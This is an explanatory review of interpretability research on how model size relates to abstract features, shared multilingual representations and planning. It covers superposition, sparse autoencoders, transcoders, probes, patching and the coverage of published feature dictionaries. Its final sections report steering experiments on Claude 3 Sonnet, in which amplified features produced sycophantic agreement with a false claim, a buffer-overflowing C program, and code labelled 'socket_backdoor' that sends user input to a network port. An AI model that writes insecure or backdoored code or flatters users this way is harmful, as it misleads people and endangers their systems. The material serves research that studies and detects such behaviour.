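# Abstract features, shared language representations and planning in large and small language models

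## Model size, features and the tools that read them

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Interpretability researchers try to explain those predictions from the numbers inside the network. Since 2024, they have reported that large models contain features for abstract ideas such as deception, representations shared by several languages, and plans for words they have yet to write. All three look weak or absent in small models.

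The best-known reports concern Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, described features in Claude 3 Sonnet for lying, sycophancy and security flaws in code. Eight months earlier, the same group had studied a tiny one-layer model, concentrating on simpler features, such as one for Arabic script. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku and found concepts common to English, French and Chinese, as well as cases where the model chose a rhyme before it began the line. Anthropic adds, in a summary for general readers, that the circuitry shared between languages increases with model scale. Outside Claude, Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, report that planning increases with size across the Qwen3 family of models.

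These models differ in more than size. Companies trained them differently, research groups studied them with different tools, and terms like "feature" and "planning" vary in meaning between studies. Any of these differences could be mistaken for an effect of size, so it matters what size measures and what each tool can detect.

### Tokens, layers and parameters

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of $d$ numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it. Researchers call the running vector at a token's position the residual stream.

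Every layer has two parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block (often "MLP" in the literature, for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, write layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

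where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream that arrives, $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention and $h_\ell$ is the stream that leaves. The formula omits a rescaling step, normalisation, which matters again further on. If one writes the recursion out, the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything that the attention heads and feed-forward blocks have added so far. Whatever an early layer writes therefore stays in the stream until some later layer cancels it, whether or not anything makes use of it. After the last layer the model compares the stream with one vector for each token in its vocabulary and so obtains a score, the logit, for every possible next token.

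The feed-forward block computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are vectors of constants, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each entry of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ is a neuron.

The entries of all these matrices and vectors are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, so an 8B model has 8 billion. For open models, whose parameters anyone can download, this number is public. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B, Google's Gemma 3 models from 1B to 27B and Meta's Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B.

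Anthropic has not published the size of its Claude models. Templeton and colleagues call Claude 3 Sonnet medium-sized and say they withhold its size for safety and competitive reasons. Lindsey and colleagues call Claude 3.5 Haiku "lightweight". So nobody outside the company can include Claude when plotting how some structure changes with parameter count. Outsiders can only guess that Claude is larger than a given open model, and that guess is probably right for the smallest open models but much less certain for one with 70 billion parameters.

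### Why one neuron seldom means one thing

Neurons in language models rarely stand for just one concept, which makes the models much harder to interpret. One neuron may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. If features are directions in space, a $d$-dimensional space has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with $d$. This causes interference, because a feature that is present makes every feature with an overlapping direction look slightly present too.

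Three features in two dimensions are enough to show it. Suppose that the residual stream has width 2 and that the model keeps track of whether a text is in French, mentions a bridge or contains a bug. Give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between them:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

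A text that is French to strength 2, with no bridge and no bug, produces the vector $2w_1 = (2, 0)$. The reading for each feature is the dot product of this vector with the feature's direction, which gives 2 for French and −1 for each of the others. The negative readings are interference, and a ReLU removes them. If French and bridge are both present at strength 1, the vector is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and the readings are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and −1, so the correct two features remain after the ReLU, but at half their true strength. If all three are present at strength 1, the directions cancel and all three readings are 0. The first coordinate alone, treated as a neuron, would be 1 for French at strength 1 and $-\tfrac12$ for either a bridge or a bug at that strength, so it can't distinguish a bridge from a bug.

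The scheme works because features seldom occur together, which is called sparsity. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that networks can learn such arrangements on their own during training. They trained a small ReLU network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, as a pentagon. Triangles like the one above also appeared.

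Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear how far this carries over to real networks, and the question is still open. Superposition predicts polysemantic neurons, but finding them does not prove superposition. Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons became polysemantic even though the network had enough neurons to give every feature its own. The underlying assumption that a concept is a straight direction also has known exceptions, since some concepts seem to occupy curved surfaces or several interacting subspaces.

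Researchers also disagree about what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions and worked with one in which a feature is a property of the input to which a *sufficiently large* network would reliably dedicate a neuron. That definition already includes model size, so finding that large models have clearer features would not be much of a discovery. Most later work, including nearly all the studies of Claude, treats a feature as a direction that some tool has recovered, so what counts as a feature depends on the tool instead.

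### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the recorded activity of the model they want to study. It rewrites each activity vector as a sum of a few features from a large set, the feature dictionary. Templeton and colleagues use an encoder, which decides how active each feature is,

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W^{enc}_{i}\cdot x + b^{enc}_i\right),$$

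and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from those activities,

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_{i}.$$

The vector $x$ has $D$ entries and holds the model's activity at one token, after a rescaling that makes its average squared length equal to $D$. $F$ is the number of features in the dictionary, normally far more than $D$, and $f_i(x)$ is the activity of feature $i$. $W^{enc}_i$ is the list of $D$ weights with which the encoder looks for feature $i$, and the constant $b^{enc}_i$ raises or lowers the bar for it. $W^{dec}_i$, also $D$ numbers, is the direction that feature $i$ adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The vector $b^{dec}$ is a fixed offset. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to minimise

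$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,\lVert W^{dec}_i\rVert_2\right].$$

$\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over a large sample of activity vectors, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the ordinary length of a vector. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on feature activity, weighted by $\lambda$. The penalty multiplies each $f_i$ by the length of $W^{dec}_i$ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without increasing sparsity, by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every decoder direction to match.

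In the triangle example, with $D = 2$, $F = 3$, offsets of zero, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ as both encoder weights and decoder directions, and $\lambda = 0.1$, the French text has $x = (2, 0)$. The encoder gives activities $(2, 0, 0)$ and the decoder returns $(2, 0)$ exactly, so the loss is only the penalty, $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. The activities $(2.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ would also rebuild $x$ exactly, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel, but their penalty would be 0.35. Since both reconstructions are exact, only the penalty favours the activities with a single active feature.

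The penalty also makes training pull activities below their true values. An activity of 1.95 in place of 2 gives a squared error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.195. The total, 0.1975, is slightly lower than the 0.2 for the correct activity. Newer designs avoid this, for instance by keeping the $k$ largest activities and setting the others to zero.

When French and bridge occur together at strength 1, the encoder outputs $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, so the decoder returns the original vector at half its length. Because the three directions sum to zero, any encoder of this form that recovers each feature correctly on its own, at every strength, will give the wrong strengths for at least one pair. Real dictionaries work in thousands of dimensions, where features interfere less with each other, but they also leave part of the activity unexplained.

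A trained dictionary is a list of numbered, unnamed directions. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, or by having another language model describe those texts. They then check that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and that changing the feature changes the model's output in the expected way. Templeton and colleagues ran both checks on a selection of features.

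Several faults in the method affect comparisons between models. A feature in one dictionary may split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary of the same model, so the apparent level of abstraction depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose. Absorption leaves gaps in general features. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a feature for that word has taken over part of the general feature's direction. Barez and colleagues report that retraining a dictionary from a different random starting point often recovers fewer than half of its features, although the common and clear ones tend to return. A search may therefore miss a feature that a small model has, so finding a feature is better evidence than failing to find one, provided someone has tested what it does.

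### From transcoders to feature circuits

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one place in the model, but it does not explain how the model computes that activity from earlier activity. For that, researchers train a transcoder, which takes the input of a feed-forward block and predicts the block's output. In the notation of Hanna and Ameisen, the input $h$ gives sparse feature activities $z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$, where $f$ is a nonlinear function, and the prediction is $W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$. The equations are almost the same as for a sparse autoencoder, but the target is the block's output instead of $h$ itself, so a transcoder can stand in for the block while the model runs.

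In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer's block and every later one. The graph therefore doesn't need long chains of features that only carry the same information upward. But cross-layer transcoders take much more computation to train. Barez and colleagues count 495 large weight matrices in a cross-layer set for a 30-layer model, compared with 60 for ordinary transcoders. They estimate that training one cross-layer set for a 9B model takes about 3,844 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors.

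With transcoders for every block, researchers can build a feature circuit, or attribution graph in Anthropic's usage, for a single prompt. They run the model on the prompt and record two things: the attention patterns, which fix how much each position draws from each other position, and the scaling factors of the normalisation steps. Then they substitute the transcoders for the feed-forward blocks, hold the recorded quantities fixed, and add an error term at each layer for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Under these conditions the substitute matches the original model exactly on that prompt, and the influence of one feature on the next is linear. The direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is

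$$A_{s\to t} = z_s \; e_t^{\top} J \, d_s ,$$

where $z_s$ is the activity of the source, $d_s$ the direction it writes, $e_t$ the encoder weights with which the target reads, and $J$ the matrix that carries a change from the place of writing to the place of reading through the stream and the frozen attention. (A cross-layer feature has one such term for each layer it writes to.)

If $z_s = 2$ and $e_t^{\top} J d_s = 0.4$, the edge has weight 0.8. If another feature contributes −0.3 and the error terms contribute 0.1, the target receives 0.6, and an offset of −0.2 brings its activation to 0.4. Every active feature can be broken down into a sum like this, and the same kind of sum connects features back to the input tokens and forward to the logits. Researchers then prune the thousands of weak edges, group features with similar meanings and label them, doing much of this by hand. Outsiders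 can do all this on open models with the Python package *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, which computes the edges and lets users set any feature to a chosen value and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

A feature circuit is exact only given the model's attention patterns and the error terms. It shows what passed between positions but not why attention moved it there. The error terms can hide a real part of the computation. When researchers ran an 18-layer test model on its cross-layer transcoder without error terms, its top prediction matched the original model's on only about half of the test prompts. Each circuit also covers only one prompt and one output token, so a claim about how a model generally does something needs many circuits or a different kind of test.

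### Encoded information and used information

Probes need far less compute. A linear probe is a classifier of the form $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the model's activity at one layer and position, $W$ and $b$ are weights trained on labelled examples, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities over the possible answers. If the probe predicts the label well on new examples, the activity contains information about the label.

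The strength of probing evidence depends first on the probe, because a flexible enough classifier can do well by memorising. The standard safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. If it scores 90 per cent on the real labels and 85 per cent on random ones, its accuracy is very weak evidence that the model represents the feature.

Even when a probe scores well on a fair test, the model may not use the information the probe finds. This is partly because the residual stream keeps what early layers wrote even when no later layer uses it. Attention also moves information in bulk. Ma and Rui point out that if the position at a line break attends strongly to the last word of the line, the vector at that position will contain the rhyme, and a probe will find it there even if no later computation uses that position. Hanna and Ameisen note that a probe could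 predict many tokens ahead in a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which would not count as planning. They therefore accept only causal evidence that a model has planned a word.

Researchers can get causal evidence by changing a model's internal activity as it runs. In steering, they add a direction $v$ to the activity $h$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, so that $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, and observe how the output changes. The direction may be a feature from a dictionary, the weights of a probe, or the difference between the average activity on two contrasting sets of texts. If adding the "French" direction makes an English reply turn French, the direction influences the reply's language. But the model may not normally control its language this way, because a strong push can disturb several features at once or act through pathways the model does not use for ordinary text.

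Activation patching stays closer to the model's ordinary behaviour, because the replacement values come from a real run. Say that the prompts are "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and that the measure $M$ is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Imagine that $M$ is −5 on the French prompt and 5 on the Italian one. The researcher runs the French prompt again but overwrites the stream at one layer and position with its value from the Italian run. If $M$ rises to 3, the patch has recovered

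$$\frac{3 - (-5)}{5 - (-5)} = 0.8$$

of the difference, and that vector evidently carries most of what decides the answer. If $M$ stays at −5, a probe may still read "Italy" from the vector with perfect accuracy, and the patch has shown that the model's answer does not depend on it, at least not on it alone.

That last qualification weakens every negative result, because networks often hold the same information in several places. Removing or replacing one copy may change nothing if the model can still use the others. The same caution applies when researchers erase the direction that a probe found and the model's behavior stays the same.

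The compute a tool requires limits which models it is used on. Ma and Rui chose probes and patching for models up to 70B because transcoders take "effectively a second training run". Anthropic can train transcoders for its own models, while Hanna and Ameisen had them for Qwen3 only up to 14B. A circuit graph built with transcoders can reveal a mechanism that nobody thought to look for, whereas a patch tests one location that the researcher chose in advance. Some of the difference found between Claude and large open models may come from the tools alone.

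## What the published feature dictionaries cover, and what they miss

Most of what researchers know about abstract features comes from a few feature dictionaries, which differ widely in size and in which layers they describe. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. OpenAI published a similar study of GPT-4 a few weeks later, with 16 million features at a single layer.

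Google DeepMind instead covered many layers of smaller models that anyone can download. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for three layers of the 27B model. The suite's total of more than 30 million features is comparable to the size of Claude's largest dictionary, but it is spread across more than 400 dictionaries averaging about 75,000 features each, and Lieberum and colleagues expect many of the features to overlap. Llama Scope, an open suite from October 2024, has 256 dictionaries, all for Llama 3.1 8B.

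Newer suites cover larger models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of the Gemma 3 family from 270M to 27B, in both base and chat versions. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) covers seven Qwen models. Two of them are mixture-of-experts models, which use only about 3 billion of their 30 or 35 billion parameters on any one token, so their size depends on which number one counts. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a second group at Alibaba, adds the chat versions of three smaller Qwen3 models. Open Qwen3 transcoders are also available for studying feature circuits, and Hanna and Ameisen used them on models up to 14B.

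Llama Scope doesn't cover models larger than 8B, so nearly everything researchers have measured at 70B comes from other tools, mainly probes and activation patching. The exception is a dictionary from Goodfire, an interpretability company. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) announced access to it through a paid or hosted interface, and Goodfire later released the dictionary itself openly. It covers only layer 50. Goodfire also published two dictionaries for DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter R1 in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*.

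| Model | Layers | Dictionaries and their features | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Middle layer only | 1M, 4M and 34M | May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | One layer | 16M | June 2024 | OpenAI |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Every layer | 16K to 128K; up to 1M at three layers | August 2024 | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 27B | 10, 22 and 34, of 46 | 128K | August 2024 | Lieberum and colleagues |
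| Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer | 32K and 128K | October 2024 | Llama Scope |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Layer 50 only | More than 45,000 | Announced December 2024 | Goodfire |
| DeepSeek R1, 671B | Layer 37 only | Two, for general reasoning and for maths | 2025 | Goodfire |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Every layer | 16K and 256K; up to 1M at four layers | December 2025 | McDougall and colleagues |
| Qwen3, up to 14B | Every feed-forward block | Transcoders | In use by 2026 | Hanna and Ameisen |
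| Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Every layer | 32K to 128K | May 2026 | *Qwen-Scope* |
| Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, chat versions | Every layer | 16K and 65K for the 1.7B model | June 2026 | He and colleagues |
| Qwen3 8B, chat version | First nine layers | Residual stream only | June 2026 | He and colleagues |

(128K here means 131,072 and 256K means 262,144. The figure for Llama 3.3 70B is a lower bound: Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, has a page for that dictionary's feature number 45,033.)

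Google DeepMind extended *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) to 27B partly because the team expected large models to contain something new. In the announcement, the team calls full coverage essential for studying "emergent behaviors that only appear at scale". Its example is C2S Scale, a 27B model that helped to find a possible new pathway for cancer therapy. This example describes what a large model did, not a structure found inside one, and DeepMind did not train its tools on that model. People using the suite can now test whether large models do contain something new.

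Such coverage takes a lot of storage and computing, and larger models need more. DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data for the Gemma 3 suite. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* reports that a first look at one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, another very large open model, required that layer's activity on 3 billion tokens, or about 33 terabytes after compression. Collecting it at 100 tokens a second would take 347 days, so Goodfire had to use much faster serving software. These demands probably explain why dictionaries for the biggest models tend to describe one layer.

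### How rare a concept can be

A dictionary has a fixed number of features, set before training, and the model it describes may have far more concepts. Which concepts get a feature then depends heavily on how often they appear. The sparse autoencoder's loss is an average over tokens, so if a concept appears on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and a feature of its own would lower the loss by $g$ on each of them, the feature improves the average by $p \times g$. For the same improvement, a concept that appears once in a million tokens has to lower the loss a thousand times as much per appearance as one that appears once in a thousand.

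One can estimate how rare the concepts in a dictionary typically are from two published numbers. Adding up how often each feature fires gives the average number of features active per token, so

$$\text{average firing rate of a live feature} = \frac{\text{features active per token}}{\text{number of live features}}.$$

Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead, rather than live, if it stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. In their largest dictionary, 65 per cent of the features were dead, which leaves $0.35 \times 33{,}554{,}432 \approx 11.7$ million live ones. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, so the average live feature fires on at most $300 / 11.7\text{ million}$ of tokens, or about one in 39,000. At three quarters of an English word per token, that is at most two or three times in a novel.

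The widest dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* have 131,072 features, with 100 active on each token, and the Qwen Team reports that hardly any are dead. The average feature is therefore active on $100/131{,}072$ of tokens, or about one in 1,300, which is once every few pages of a novel. The average feature in Claude's largest dictionary is active about 30 times less often.

These are averages, and a minority of frequent features pulls them up, so the typical feature in both dictionaries fires less often than the average. The number of active features is also partly a choice. McDougall and colleagues released dictionaries of 1M features for the same layer with targets from 10 to 150 active features per token. If every feature were live, the average rate would run from one token in 105,000 to one in 7,000. A dictionary with a low target records fewer of the weaker appearances of its concepts, but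 the concepts are no rarer in the text.

Still, the gap of 30 is large enough to matter for comparisons between models. If a researcher finds a feature for some unusual form of deceit in Claude's 34M dictionary but not in a 128K dictionary of an 8B model, the small model may lack the concept, or its dictionary may only have room for more common ones. Dictionary size would be a much weaker explanation if the 128K dictionary lacked a feature for something as common as French text.

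Dead features make a dictionary smaller than its label suggests. Claude's 34M dictionary has eight times as many features as the 4M one, but only 4.3 times as many live ones. The share of dead features was 35 per cent in the 4M dictionary and 2 per cent in the 1M dictionary. A feature usually dies when a ReLU sets it to zero on every token, because it then receives no gradient that could change its weights. To counter this, the Qwen Team added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct part of what the live ones miss.

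Some features counted as dead may only be very rare. If a feature fires independently on each token with probability $p$, the chance that it never fires in 10 million tokens is about $e^{-10^7 p}$. At one token in 10 million that chance is 37 per cent, and at one in 3 million it is about 4 per cent. Real topics cluster, with many mentions in one document and none in the next thousand, which makes them easier to miss. At one token in 39,000 the risk is negligible.

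Good reconstruction also does not show that a dictionary includes rare concepts. Claude's dictionaries explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activity. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a retest of 44 released dictionaries, reports 77 per cent for a Gemma Scope dictionary of Gemma 2 2B with about 38 features active, and 81 per cent for another with about 76. The Gemma figures come from a smaller model and different texts, so they do not show that the Gemma dictionaries are better. A concept that appears on one token in a million, and accounts for a tenth of the variance there, contributes about one ten-millionth of the total, so a dictionary could miss thousands of such concepts with little effect on its score.

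### Splitting and absorption

A bigger dictionary can still miss rare concepts, because training can use the extra features to split common ones. Suppose a feature for bridges fires on one token in 1,000, and replacing it with separate features for suspension bridges and stone bridges would lower the loss by 0.05 on each of those tokens. The average loss over all tokens would fall by 0.00005. If a rare concept appears on one token in a million, and giving it a feature would lower the loss by 2 each time, the average would fall by only 0.000002, which is 25 times less than the reduction from splitting the bridge feature.

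Feature splitting makes any count of abstract features depend on the dictionary's size. McDougall and colleagues list it as an open problem they hope others will work on, along with measuring how much a dictionary misses when a wider one finds more.

Absorption is worse for this purpose because it makes a general feature unreliable. For example, the feature for words that start with S fails to activate on "short". Let $u$ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and $v$ its direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles, so that the activity on "short" is $u + v$. A faithful dictionary has one feature for each direction, both active at strength 1. With the penalty weight of 0.1 used earlier, its penalty is 0.2.

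If the "short" feature instead has direction $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ and fires at strength $\sqrt2$, it reconstructs $u+v$ exactly by itself. If the encoder of the S feature reads along $u - v$, that feature still gives 1 on other words with S but gives 0 on "short". Reconstruction is perfect in both versions, but the penalty drops to 0.141 in this one, so training favours it even though its S feature misses "short". Penalising or capping the number of active features has the same effect, because "short" now needs one active feature instead of two.

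The model in this example does represent the S in "short", but the dictionary fails to show it. In the same way, a feature for deception could fail to activate on a familiar kind of fraud that has its own feature, and a researcher would conclude that the model's concept of deception is narrower than it is. Studies of abstract features try to show that a feature responds to an idea in many forms, and absorption damages that property.

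There is some indirect evidence that wider dictionaries suffer more from splitting and absorption. He and colleagues ran Qwen3 1.7B with its attention outputs replaced by dictionary reconstructions. With the same number of active features, the 65K dictionaries recovered the model's performance less stably across layers than the 16K ones. They suggest splitting and absorption as possible reasons but tested for neither. At one early layer, the wide dictionary also reconstructed the activity unusually badly, which could simply mean that training failed there.

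DeepMind addresses absorption in the Gemma 3 suite with Matryoshka training, which requires the first few features in the dictionary to rebuild the activity on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the whole dictionary. If the first group contains the S feature but not the "short" feature, its squared error on "short" is 1 when the S feature fires and rebuilds $u$, and 2 when it doesn't fire. The extra error of 1 is much larger than the 0.059 by which absorption reduces the penalty.

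How well this works in practice is less clear. Google DeepMind wrote that the technique resolves "certain flaws" in the first Gemma Scope. The team's more technical post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, claims only that it helps reduce absorption, and McDougall and colleagues leave open whether it resolves splitting. The post also says that the team no longer prioritizes basic research on sparse autoencoders, so outside researchers may have to test how well the technique works.

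### Widths that change with the model

Suites also differ in how they scale the number of features with model size, which can itself produce a trend across models. The Qwen Team used 16 features per residual-stream dimension for its dense models, so the dictionary grows from 32K features for the 1.7B model to 80K for the 27B model. A concept could appear in the larger model's dictionary just because that dictionary has 2.5 times as many features. DeepMind offers the same dictionary sizes for Gemma 3 270M and 27B. If the larger model represents more concepts, a dictionary of the same size captures a smaller share of them, which biases the comparison against the larger model.

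The bias against large models may be stronger for feature circuits. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries of about 262,000 features for finding features tied to a particular behaviour, but suggests that people who build circuits may want transcoders with about 16,000 features, since the computation grows very large for bigger models. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, the kind Anthropic used on Claude 3.5 Haiku, only for the 270M and 1B models. Anyone who compares Haiku's circuits with those of a 27B open model is therefore also comparing two kinds of transcoder.

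### The layer and the training text

A feature dictionary can only include concepts present at the point in the model where it is trained. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet partly to save computation, since the residual stream is smaller than the feed-forward layer, and partly because they expected to find abstract features there. They may well have been right, but their feature counts leave out concepts that the model computes only in later layers. The dictionaries are somewhat more likely to include concepts from earlier layers, since these usually remain in the residual stream.

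The open dictionaries for large models cover only some of the layers. Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B covers only the fiftieth of 80 layers, so it could miss a concept that peaks at layer 35 or layer 70. He et al. cover only the first quarter of Qwen3 8B, which is a poor place to look for abstract ideas if Templeton et al. are right that the middle layers are where to find them. Even with full coverage, quality varies by depth. In Qwen3 1.7B, the dictionaries for the residual stream recovered most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did much worse in the next few, and then gradually improved.

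A dictionary's coverage also depends on the text used to train it. A concept that hardly occurs in that text will not get a feature, however well the model represents it. He and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, which presumably has less flattery and fewer scams than the open web. Lieberum and colleagues used text similar to the Gemma models' training data. For Gemma 3's chat versions, McDougall and colleagues further trained the base-model dictionaries on the models' replies to real users' prompts. Claude 3 Sonnet is a chat model, so comparing its dictionary with one for a base model mixes the effect of size with the effect of chat training.

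### Wrong labels

A feature in the dictionary can be impossible to find if its label is wrong, because most people search by label. Language models write most of the labels. McDougall and colleagues check theirs by giving a model some passages on which the feature fires and some on which it doesn't, and asking for an explanation. They then give a model that explanation with a shuffled list of passages and ask which ones made the feature fire. Rarer features scored somewhat better in Gemma 3 1B. But the test only measures whether a description predicts firing, so a description can pass even if the feature has no effect on what the model does.

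Many public labels have not passed even that. On Neuronpedia, the label for feature 45,033 in Goodfire's 70B dictionary is "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres" (a fashion brand, the German for a set of teeth, electric bicycles and the French for trees). A small Gemini model wrote the label, which has no score. Feature 44,478 in the same dictionary has no explanation at all. Two examples are too few to estimate an error rate, and some features may have no clear meaning to label. But these examples show why a text search for "deception" that returns nothing is poor evidence that a 70B model has no feature for it.

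One problem is that the labelling model may have few examples to work from. Neuronpedia's pages for this dictionary draw on 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 1.28 million tokens. A feature that fires as rarely as the average one in Claude's largest dictionary would fire about 33 times in that sample. A feature that fires once in a million tokens would fire about once, so the labelling model would have to name its concept from a single passage.

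Researchers can search for features without relying on their labels. The Qwen Team compares each feature's average activity on texts that have some property with its average activity on texts that don't, and takes the features with the largest differences. This would find an unlabelled deception feature, if there is one, but also features for anything else that differs between the two sets of texts, such as length or tone. So researchers still have to change the feature and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

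## Features for deception, sycophancy and insecure code in Claude

Templeton and colleagues looked for features connected with harm in Claude 3 Sonnet, in work Anthropic published in May 2024. They usually wrote a prompt about the idea they wanted to find, noted which features fired, and discarded any that also fired on contrasting prompts. For insecure code, they fitted a linear classifier to separate a small set of safe and vulnerable programs by feature activity, which identified the features that differed most.

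They tested the candidates by clamping, a form of steering that fixes a feature's activity at a chosen value. They split the residual stream at the middle layer into the dictionary's reconstruction and the leftover error, changed one feature in the reconstruction, and added the error back untouched. If $m_i$ is the feature's highest activity on the dictionary's training text and $c$ is the chosen multiple, the model continues from

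$$\tilde{x} = x + \left(c\,m_i - f_i(x)\right) W^{dec}_i$$

at every token. Suppose a feature is silent on a prompt and its maximum is 8. Clamping it to 5 times the maximum adds 40 units of its direction, while no text in the training sample would have added more than 8. A negative multiple subtracts the direction.

Getting interesting results typically required setting a feature's activation outside the range it takes in ordinary text. At around 100 times the maximum in that range, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated. Templeton and colleagues suspect that they needed such extreme values because related features normally activate together and they were changing only one.

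### Bugs, vulnerabilities and backdoors

Code gives the clearest evidence because people seldom disagree about whether a program has a bug. One feature fires when a Python function that should add "left" and "right" contains the misspelling "rihgt". It fires on the same typo in C and Scheme but not in English walking directions, so it is not a general typo detector. It also fires on division by zero, array overflows and adding a string to a number. Templeton and colleagues found no other feature that covered such different programming languages. Their other Python features also fired to some extent on Java, but not on a distant language like Haskell.

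Clamping the bug feature to 3 times its maximum on correct code made Sonnet print an error message for a bug that wasn't there. Clamping it to −5 times its maximum on code with a typo made Sonnet give the output that the correct program would have produced. Adding one more line marker to the end of that prompt made Sonnet rewrite the function without the typo, though this last effect depended on the details of the prompt.

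The insecure-code feature fires on programs with security vulnerabilities, on prose that discusses such vulnerabilities in general, and on pictures of people getting past security measures. This is the best evidence in the paper that a safety-related feature is abstract, because these inputs share no wording and Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionary on text alone.

Turning the feature up made Sonnet write insecure code. In a short C program that copies the text "Hello, World!", the unmodified model reserved 14 bytes, one for each of the 13 characters and one for the zero byte that ends a string. With the feature at 5 times its maximum, it reserved 13, so the copy ran one byte past the end of the buffer. It also left out the line that frees the memory.

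A third feature fires on discussions of backdoors, or hidden ways into a system. It also fires on images of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, jewellery with a USB drive inside and advertisements for keyloggers (software that records what someone types). These products all secretly collect or carry information. When the researchers turned this feature up, Sonnet wrote a program that opened a network port and sent the user's input to it, with helpful comments and a variable called "socket_backdoor". Someone hiding a backdoor would be unlikely to label it, so the feature may represent the topic of backdoors more than the intention to conceal one.

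### Flattery

In its summary of the work, Anthropic uses "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs or wishes instead of true ones. The sycophantic-praise feature is narrower and fires on lavish compliments such as "Your wisdom is unquestionable". Many of the examples look like film dialogue.

When this feature was set to 5 times its maximum, Sonnet told a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" that he was an unmatched genius. The unmodified model replied that the saying is old and well known. The steered answer is fully sycophantic because it accepts a false claim as well as flattering the user. But one example isn't enough to tell whether the feature makes Sonnet agree with false beliefs in general or only makes it praise users effusively, which in this case implied agreement. A better test would ask the steered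 model a question where the user is wrong and there is nothing to praise.

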